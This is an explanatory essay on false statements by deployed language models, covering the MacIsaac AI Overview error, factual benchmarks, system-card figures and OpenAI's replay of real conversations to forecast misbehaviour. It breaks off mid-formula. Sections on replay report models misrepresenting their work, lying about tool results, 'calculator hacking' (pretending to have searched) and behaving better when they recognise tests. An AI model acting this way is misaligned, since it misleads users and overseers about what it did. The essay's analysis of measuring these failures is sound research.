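# Preventing or repairing factual harms from deployed language models

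## What factual harms are, and the claim that labs can only react to them

Language models are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and produce AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Some of what they write is false, and some of these falsehoods harm people. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, a community north of Halifax in Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because its leaders had read online that he had convictions related to sexual assault and internet luring. He had no such convictions. An AI Overview had mixed up his biography with that of another man with the same surname, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025).

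A factual harm is an injury to a user or a third party caused by a false statement that a model presented as true. MacIsaac, who had asked the system nothing, was a third party. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists other failures, including nonexistent court precedents that appeared in legal briefs and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that the airline did not offer. The definition excludes other things people complain about, such as insults, accurate instructions for something dangerous, and leaks of true private information.

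A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces as fact. Most hallucinations harm nobody. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different wrong answers. Errors of this kind usually come from gaps in parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. In the MacIsaac error, by contrast, the system had web pages to draw on but mixed up two people. Google uses the word "hallucinate" only for invention without a source. Either kind of error can harm a person who is falsely accused, but the two may need different remedies, because a measure that fills gaps in a model's knowledge may do nothing about misread pages.

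Measures against these errors are either proactive or reactive. A proactive measure reduces or detects factual errors before anyone has reported a particular failure, while a reactive measure is one a company takes because someone reported a failure. A measure can be proactive even after a model's release, as when a company samples its own live conversations and finds a false claim before any user complains.

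### Where each measure acts in the life of a model

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose model into stages that overlap in practice. The table uses their stages but lists testing separately.

| Stage | What the developer does | Measures against false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and pretraining | Gathers text from across the internet and trains a base model to predict it | Filtering the text; the model gains its parametric knowledge here |
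| Post-training | Refines the base model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers | Training for abstention (declining, or saying that one does not know) and for calibration (claims held at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) |
| System integration | Connects the model to search, filters and an interface | Grounding: basing answers on documents that the user supplies or the system retrieves at the time of the question |
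| Tests before release | Puts questions to the model, invites experts to attack it, replays old conversations | Measuring and forecasting errors; the lab publishes results in a system card, its report on the model at release |
| Release | Opens the system to users, sometimes a few at a time | Warnings; a small first audience |
| Monitoring and updates | Studies production traffic (users' real conversations) and changes the system | Detecting errors before a report (proactive); repairing them after one (reactive) |

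Pretraining takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, so developers do not repeat it to correct a fact. They update a released system by fine-tuning it further or connecting it to databases of recent facts. Repairs therefore tend to happen at later stages and to leave most of what pretraining put into the weights unchanged.

The last stage also informs the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy, and that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content. A complaint about one model can thus help prevent errors in the next, so prevention and reaction are less separate than the definitions suggest.

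### The reactive view

The reactive view is that labs, the companies that build these models, can respond to factual harms only after the harms surface. The best-known statements of this view come from companies explaining a new product, often one that had just embarrassed them. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 statement that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. Microsoft had made a stronger claim two months earlier, a week after adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine. In *The new Bing & Edge*, it called public use the only way to improve a product so unlike anything before it.

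Google's version of the claim is the most directly about facts. After AI Overviews gave some widely mocked answers in May 2024, Google published a post, *AI Overviews*, that listed what it had done before launch: attacks by its own testers, trials on samples of typical queries, and a test on a share of live search traffic. "But there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature," the company added, noting that practically no one had typed one of the offending questions into Google before. Google takes the same attitude in the product's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, which warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and asks users to report them.

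None of these companies lays out a full argument, but one can be assembled from what they and others have written. It rests on three premises, each of which has some merit.

People use general-purpose models for more purposes than any tester can list. OpenAI began selling access to its models in June 2020 and found, looking back two years later, that misuse often differed from the kinds it had feared most. Bengio and colleagues, who have no product to defend, also conclude that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail. They cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The warm models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals, so a lab that relied on the benchmarks would have noticed very little of the change.

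False statements also outnumber true ones. For any person's birthday, one date is right and the other 364 or 365 are wrong, and a model can't learn a pattern that predicts the right one. A tester can check a model on a few thousand such facts, but users ask about millions of people, firms, drugs and bylaws, and tests don't cover most of them.

The severity of a factual harm depends on who is affected and what they do next. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in the lung (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). If the allegation is right, the same reassurance would have done no damage to a reader whose symptoms had a trivial cause. A tester who sees only the text cannot tell the two readers apart.

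Microsoft's and OpenAI's accounts call for some caution. The evidence in Microsoft's post concerned the chatbot's tone in long sessions more than its factual accuracy, and OpenAI's remarks were mostly about deliberate misuse. A company that wants to release early also has an interest in believing that it can learn only by releasing. Clifton van der Linden, who studies AI-generated misinformation at McMaster University, told The Globe and Mail that the current race between AI companies does not reward accuracy.

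The companies also act as if they can do more than react to harms. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. Its later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, repeated the company's preference for learning from gradual release and added that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize."

### Three readings of the claim

"Labs can only react" can mean at least three different things:

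- Futility: nothing that a lab does before release reduces factual harm.
- Blindness: work before release reduces errors in general, but it cannot find the particular errors that will injure somebody.
- Remainder: some errors will always need repair, whatever a lab does beforehand.

The claim that labs can only react to factual harms is false if a change made before release lowered the rate of false statements, including statements that people act on. Much of the evidence for this already exists. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The share of right answers fell only slightly, from 24% to 22%. Because these are different models, the comparison can't isolate which step in their development produced the drop in errors, but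 the newer model had the lower error rate before release. The figures don't establish that fewer errors mean less harm, because little depends on the answers to SimpleQA questions. Still, for the claim to hold, training would have to leave exactly the harmful errors untouched, which is possible but would be a strange coincidence.

The claim that labs cannot foresee factual harms is much harder to dismiss. A fair test would be for a lab to list, before release, the kinds of false statement it expects to cause injury, and for outsiders to check later what share of the reported injuries fit the list. A high share would refute the claim. But a lab will normally fix the failures it predicts, and a failure that never happens leaves no incident to count. Researchers would have to put the same questions to the model as it was before the fix, or work backwards from known incidents and ask whether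 the tests available at the time could have caught them.

Rare failures are the best support for the claim that labs can only react to factual harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying old conversations with a new model to see how it would behave, and warns that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one case.

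Whether labs can foresee particular harms depends on what "particular" means. No tester would have thought to check whether a search summary calls Ashley MacIsaac a sex offender, but a tester could well have thought to check what happens when someone searches for a person who shares a surname with the subject of crime reports, since confusion between namesakes is an old problem. It is close to true that labs cannot foresee a single false sentence, but whether they can foresee a class of error is an open question that experiments can settle. Google wrote that it makes changes that help with "broad sets of queries, including new ones that we haven't seen yet," rather than fixing queries one by one. If a repair can reach questions that nobody has asked yet, a preventive measure can too, provided that somebody thinks of the class of error in time.

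The remainder reading, that no lab can prevent every false statement, is the weakest of the claims. Only a system that answered questions at full volume for a long time, without declining most of them or ever making a harmful false statement, could refute it. It is probably true, because a model can be confident and wrong, a source can be mistaken, and facts change after training ends. OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, but abstaining would not prevent all of these errors. Bengio and colleagues find that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical uses require. Still, the remainder reading is compatible with a lab preventing 99 harms in 100, so it does not show that prevention is worth little. That conclusion requires the futility reading, or at least the blindness reading.

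The reactive view also depends on repair working, which its proponents tend to assume. Bengio and colleagues say that fixes after release are difficult because they disrupt services that already depend on the model, and that current measures at that stage have limited effectiveness.

### Coverage, cost and exposure

Comparing measures requires looking at both their coverage and their drawbacks. Coverage is the share of harmful errors that a measure reaches. Drawbacks include expense, computing power, delay and the useful answers that users lose. A model that declined every question would have complete coverage but no value. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the SimpleQA questions, which is a drawback wherever a user would have been better off with a guess. A measure with few drawbacks that reaches only a tenth of the harmful errors may still be worth having if no other measure reaches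 that tenth.

Time enters as well, because an error goes on reaching people until somebody corrects it. A rough measure of how many false answers a fault produces is:

exposure = answers per day × error rate × days until repair

The error rate here is the share of all answers that contain the fault. In an example with invented numbers, a system gives 500 million answers a day and one fault affects 1 in 100,000 of them, which makes 5,000 false answers a day. If the company takes 14 days to notice and repair the fault, users will have received 70,000 false answers.

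Halving the error rate before release would reduce the total to 35,000, and so would repairing the model in 7 days instead of 14. The two are equivalent only if the repair is complete, and repairs often are not, because people can word the same question in many ways. If the repair works for 60% of the phrasings, and users choose each phrasing equally often, 2,000 false answers a day remain, which add up to another 70,000 over the next five weeks. If the lab had also halved the error rate before release, 1,000 a day would remain.

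Something like this happened to MacIsaac. The Globe and Mail found that searching his name alone no longer returned an AI-written biography, but adding a town connected to the other man still produced a summary that called him "convicted of sexual assault." Google has since removed that summary too.

A large test before release would probably miss a fault that affects one answer in ten million, but at this volume that fault still produces 50 false answers a day. Exposure measures how many false answers people receive, not how many people are harmed. Most of those 50 might go to people who ignore them or know better, while a single one read by someone booking a concert can do harm before there is anything to report.

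## Testing models for factual errors before release

The exposure formula requires an error rate, which a lab usually measures before release by asking the model questions and counting the false answers. The lab then uses this rate to decide whether to train the model further, delay it or release it as it is, but the test itself does not make the model more accurate.

### How a factual test works

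Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describes one such test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The firm chose fields that account for 44% of US wages and where people increasingly use language models for work that depends on exact facts.

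An automated agent drafted the questions from official documentation and other well-recognised sources, and people reviewed them. Each question had to have a single short answer, such as a date or a name, that an expert in the field would know. The agent revised ambiguous drafts. For example, it turned "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer had nothing to do with programming. Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many labs and used the results to keep the set difficult. A model's error rate is therefore probably much higher on these questions than on what people usually ask.

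SimpleQA, the OpenAI test on which o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrong, works in much the same way, except that people wrote its questions. Both tests grade models against reference answers, so a model loses a point for a correct answer when the reference answer is wrong or out of date. Google researchers selected 1,000 questions from SimpleQA to create SimpleQA Verified, partly because the original contained duplicates and faulty reference answers.

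The tester then decides whether the model may use search or supplied documents. AA-Omniscience allows neither, so it measures what the model learned in training. According to OpenAI figures reported by CCStartup (2026), 5.8% of GPT-5.2's answers contained incorrect information with web browsing, compared with 10.9% without it. A test without search will therefore overstate the errors of a chatbot that can search, and the opposite mismatch will understate them.

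A test's instructions also affect its results. Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if it was confident and said that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. Few users add such instructions, so a model may well guess more in ordinary use than it does on the test.

A person or another model then grades the answers. AA-Omniscience sorts them into four categories. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right because it lacks the required precision, and 28.0 is wrong. If the model replies that it cannot be certain without a reliable source, the reply counts as an abstention. Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its grades matched manual grading better than those of three other models, including the larger GPT-5.

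### Accuracy, wrong answers and guessing

Let *c* be the number of right answers, *p* the partly right ones, *i* the wrong ones and *a* the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

guessing rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 for a model that gets every question wrong to 100 for one that gets every question right. A model that abstained from every question would score 0. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above 0, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. The most cautious model tested attempted 42% of the questions.

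Accuracy and the guessing rate have different denominators, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The table shows this for six models. The first four rows use figures from Jackson and colleagues, and the GPT-5.4 row uses rounded figures from the news site Aigazine. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. Figures marked "about" were calculated from the published ones using the formulas above.

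| Model | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Guessing rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | about 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 50% | about 45% | about 89% | about 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

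GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions because it declined to answer less often. A test that reported only accuracy would have given them the same score.

Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model that now leads the ranking, has an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. The index is the accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so 12% of the model's answers were wrong. The model did not correctly answer 21% of the questions, so its guessing rate is 12 divided by 21, or 57%. Artificial Analysis publishes whole numbers, so rounding alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

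When it doesn't know an answer, Fable 5.2 thus guesses more than twice as often as Claude 4.5 Haiku did, but it gives about half as many wrong answers overall because it knows far more of the answers. Its lead would probably be wider on identical questions, since Fable was tested on version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy. The share of wrong answers is the figure to use in the exposure formula. The guessing rate matters to someone who suspects that the model doesn't know an answer and wants to know whether it will say so.

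A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. On Artificial Analysis's earlier ranking, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The lowest rate on the current version is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Regardless of their accuracy, these two answered at most about 4% of all questions wrong, no more than a third of Fable's share. Fable still scores higher on the index because it answers so many questions correctly.

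Whether that makes Fable the safer model depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The index gives right and wrong answers equal weight, but other weights are possible. A hypothetical model that is right on 60% of the questions and has a guessing rate of 4% would be wrong on 1.6% of them. With equal weights, it scores 58.4 and Fable scores 67. If a wrong answer counts twice as much as a right one, it scores 56.8 and Fable scores 55. If a wrong answer counts five times as much, the scores are 52 and 19. Equal weights seem fair for a pub quiz but are much too lenient for questions about drug doses.

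### Grading long answers claim by claim

Most answers that people act on are longer than a date or a name. A three-paragraph answer may contain ten claims, nine of them true, and marking the whole answer right or wrong would hide this. Testers therefore have a grader identify the claims and check each one, usually with web access because there is no reference answer.

In August 2025 OpenAI published results of this kind for GPT-5, using prompts from ChatGPT's production traffic and with browsing switched on:

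| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major wrong claim | Right claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (older) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (older) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps detect models that look more accurate only because they say less. gpt-5-thinking made only slightly fewer correct claims per answer than o3, while its share of wrong claims was almost two thirds lower. If the grader marked every claim either right or wrong, o3 made about 1.1 wrong claims per answer and gpt-5-thinking about 0.3. The improvement from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main is less impressive because the share of wrong claims fell by only a quarter and the number of correct claims per answer fell by 13%.

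These results are stronger evidence against the futility reading than the SimpleQA comparison is, because the prompts came from real users. Like that comparison, though, they don't show which of the wrong claims would have harmed anyone.

The error rates in such a table depend on the grader, and its mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. If 130 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags about 126, so the reported error rate is 12.6%, close to the true 13%. If only 10 are false, it flags 9 of them and about 10 true claims. The reported rate is then 1.9% when the true rate is 1%, and about half of the flagged claims are true. A lab that reports rates near 1% therefore needs a very good grader, or people to recheck whatever the grader flags.

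According to Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports that 1.1% of claims from GPT-5 Thinking were wrong, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of answers with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. An AI model with web access graded the models' answers to thousands of prompts meant to resemble real conversations. GPT-5.1 did worse on both measures than the model it replaced, so a newer model is not always more accurate.

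GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% in the first card to 1.1% in the later one, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A simple improvement in the model would not move these figures in opposite directions. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counts claims, and it warns in more recent cards that the figures for older models may come from later versions of them. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence for comparisons within one card, but not for trends across several.

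Grading a long answer against a list of criteria can catch bad advice that contains no false sentence, which claim-by-claim grading would miss. HealthBench, an OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote. One is whether the model refers an emergency to a doctor, which does not directly measure factual accuracy. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

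### What the labs publish

OpenAI used another method to report factual accuracy for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI writes that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives the results in a chart without saying how many conversations the test contained. It also warns that the error rates are much higher than those in production because it picked conversations in which models had already made errors, so the results don't show how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use.

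*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for factual hallucinations and input hallucinations. To test for factual hallucinations, Anthropic used SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and an in-house question set called 100Q-Hard, all without search, and subtracted the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. An input hallucination occurs when a request assumes something that is not there and the model responds as if it were. For example, a lawyer might ask for a summary of a judgment but forget to attach it, and the model might summarise a judgment anyway. Anthropic also tests whether a model accepts a false premise in a question or gives way when the user insists.

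CCStartup reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded properly to 89.5% of prompts that asked for a tool it did not have and 91.8% of prompts that referred to missing context. Mythos scored 84.8% and 93.8%. The article calls these results similar to OpenAI's error rates of 5.8% to 10.9%. The failure rates are similar in size, but Anthropic chose prompts designed to trip the model up and OpenAI chose prompts that resemble everyday use, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

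Anthropic reported in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that, on factual questions without search, the new model abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic knew this when it released the model. The decision may have been sensible, since the model was better at other things and the net difference was small. Because Anthropic had tested the model before release, it did not have to wait for complaints to learn that the model would state more falsehoods on such questions.

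The November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on honesty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists it among the tests of alignment, or whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Fable and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards.

Google has disclosed less, at least in the past. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described its tests only briefly and withheld many of the results. He contrasted it with Anthropic's 150-page card, though he found several similar omissions there too. Outside tests can make up for some of this. The 4% guessing rate for the Gemini 4 models comes from Artificial Analysis, which asks every company's models the same questions and publishes its formulas. But it cannot replay a company's production traffic, so outsiders still depend on what the lab chooses to release for error rates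 in real use.

### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

A published error rate can also change within hours. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a table that included an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. showed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m., by which time most readers could open the page, showed 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, the figures were back to 4.2% and 12.2%.

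Both models improved in the middle version, but Astra improved proportionally more. Its advantage over Sol rose from a factor of 2.9 to 4.7, then returned to 2.9.

OpenAI told Forlini that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because such settings are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revise a score.

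The explanation is believable, but it seriously weakens the 4.2% figure. If the noise is a few percentage points, the result could as easily have been 2% or 7%, and the comparison with Sol holds only because Sol's figure is so much larger. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card provides "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. With 500 items, chance alone gives a margin of about 1.8 points on either side of 4.2%; with 5,000 items, the margin is about 0.6 points, so a change to 2% would almost certainly come from a different setup.

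OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the benchmark behind the 4.2% among its alignment tests, so the figure should not be read as the share of Astra's answers that are false. The announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do and what tools it has. This is probably the same test, since the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is about three, although OpenAI does not say so. If it is, the benchmark counts statements such as a false report that the model has run a search, and does not measure how often Astra gets a date or a dose wrong. Such statements can also hurt people, since a user who believes that the model has checked something may not check it again.

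OpenAI notes in the announcement that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", meaning that it ran each test at several settings for how long the model reasons and published the best result. It also notes that its research setup may differ slightly from ChatGPT. Someone who uses ChatGPT at a faster setting may therefore get less accurate answers than those scored in the table.

### What tests miss and what they cost

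A test can find only the kinds of errors its questions cover. AA-Omniscience covers law, medicine and software because of their economic importance, and it has no questions about whether MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, has a criminal record. It also runs without search, so it could not have caught the error about him, which came from misreading web pages. Tests that supply the documents, such as Google's FACTS benchmarks, come closer to testing for this kind of error. A test written specifically for it would come closer still. It would include a few hundred pairs of people who share a name, with one of each pair the subject of crime reports. The model would answer with search switched on, and a grader would check whether it confused the two people.

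Tests that require one short, exact answer also exclude questions with no reference answer, such as whether a person with a sore leg and shortness of breath should see a doctor tonight. Experts who read the whole output can find faults that comparison with a list of answers would miss. In one exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card, teams used the model on biology problems. Anthropic concluded that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new small variations were, faults that a grader checking each claim separately might have missed.

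The size of a test limits which errors it can find, even within the topics it covers. Spread evenly, 6,000 questions on 42 topics come to about 143 per topic. By the statistical rule of three, a model that answered all 143 correctly could still have an error rate of 2% on that topic, which would mean thousands of false answers if hundreds of thousands of users asked about it. Replaying past conversations gives a larger and more realistic sample, but one without reference answers.

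Testing mostly takes people's time. Jackson and colleagues automated question writing, which saves time and makes it easy to add topics, but people still had to review the results. Expert grading is harder to automate. HealthBench requires paying physicians to write its criteria, and a model that applies those criteria can make mistakes. The tests also have to be run carefully. OpenAI corrected its HealthBench figures for Astra on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original runs. The clinicians' score is 63.4 in the launch announcement and 64.7 in the corrected card.

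Testers must also decide how many questions to publish. Outsiders can check public questions, but labs can train on them, and a model that has memorised the answers will look more accurate than it is. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched version 1.1 of its test in October 2026, it compared 86 models' scores on the two sets. The models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions, which is good evidence against widespread training on them.

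Test questions become less useful as models improve. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39% in November 2025 and later reached 65% with Claude Fable 5. Within a year of the test's first appearance, Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy, and Fable 5.2 then scored 79% on the rest. OpenAI believes that differences between the best models on the original HealthBench, little more than a year old, will soon be mostly noise. Replacing a test costs money and makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Most models scored lower on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, though the models themselves had not changed. To find out whether this year's model is more accurate than last year's, a tester has to run both on the new questions, and an outsider can do that only while the company still offers the old model.

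## Predicting error rates by replaying real conversations

Tests like AA-Omniscience use questions chosen for the test. In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method that uses real ChatGPT conversations instead. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it answer messages from past conversations, counts the bad answers, and uses the count to predict how often the model will give bad answers after release.

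### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent production traffic, after software has removed account details and other identifying information. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the old model's reply and everything later.
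2. The candidate model writes its own reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any that matter to their list.
4. A grader model with fixed instructions labels each reply for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

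If the grader flags 30 of 200,000 replayed answers, the forecast is 15 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues measure the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so this forecast would be off by a factor of 1.5 if the real rate were either 10 or 22.5 per 100,000.

The candidate model writes only one reply per conversation, so the replay misses cases where a user disputes the new answer and the model gives in. However, early trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

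Using real conversations does help with another problem: models often recognise tests and may behave better in them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% or more of conventional test material.

### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised forecasts, which the team could not have fitted to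 the outcomes.

OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5 and warns that occasional errors can be roughly ten times larger. So a typical forecast can distinguish a behaviour that affects 10 replies in 100,000 from one that affects 100, but it can't reliably show that a new model is 20% better than the old one.

The researchers also tested whether replay could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual launch test, a set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the usual test in 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported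 that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time." That figure covers only the 13 larger changes, which the researchers could identify only once they knew how much each rate had changed, and none of the 13 concerned factual accuracy.

Replay was about as accurate on average as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It also beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed a lot, which are the cases a lab most needs to know about.

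The most encouraging result concerns "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later used GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's conversations, the automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. Calculator hacking is only one, fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

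The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that changes in what users ask could not affect the result. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can probably remove many of these differences, though live web search, which many factual answers depend on, is among the harder things to copy.

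### Why these were not forecasts of factual accuracy

The 20 behaviours were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and kinds of misalignment. Five were closely related to factual accuracy, though none covered it in general. The table gives the rates of these five per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | What the grader looked for | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
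|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misrepresented work | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result | 65 | 198 | 207 |
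| Calculator hacking | Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted almost exactly that increase. Replay also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall to less than half the old model's rate, but it rose.

Even a perfect forecast of fabricated facts would leave out most hallucinations. The grader flags a wrong drug dose, for example, only if something in the model's reasoning contradicts it. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts, in this narrow sense, in about 0.3% of replies. OpenAI checked gpt-5-thinking's answers claim by claim and found a major factual error in 4.8% of them, about 15 times the rate. The models and graders differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the narrower category misses.

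OpenAI writes that the method "could be applied to simulate any deployment-time model property," which would include factual errors. It had already done something similar in the claim-by-claim check just mentioned, from its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). People who independently checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. OpenAI repeated the check for GPT-5.2, but neither card compares the result with the model's error rate after release.

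More recent system cards instead replay conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so their results can't give an error rate for ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error because it made more claims per response. OpenAI has the representative conversations, the fact-checking grader and the traffic after release, but in these documents it does not combine them to forecast factual error rates.

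Privacy protection makes such a forecast harder. OpenAI suspects that its removal of identifying information causes false alarms for fabricated facts, and that it may affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. OpenAI doesn't explain how, but a question about a person makes little sense without the name. If software deleted "Ashley MacIsaac" from a conversation, replaying it couldn't reveal that the model confuses him with someone else.

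### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *r* of conversations, and a lab replays *n* of them. The chance that it sees no failure at all is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

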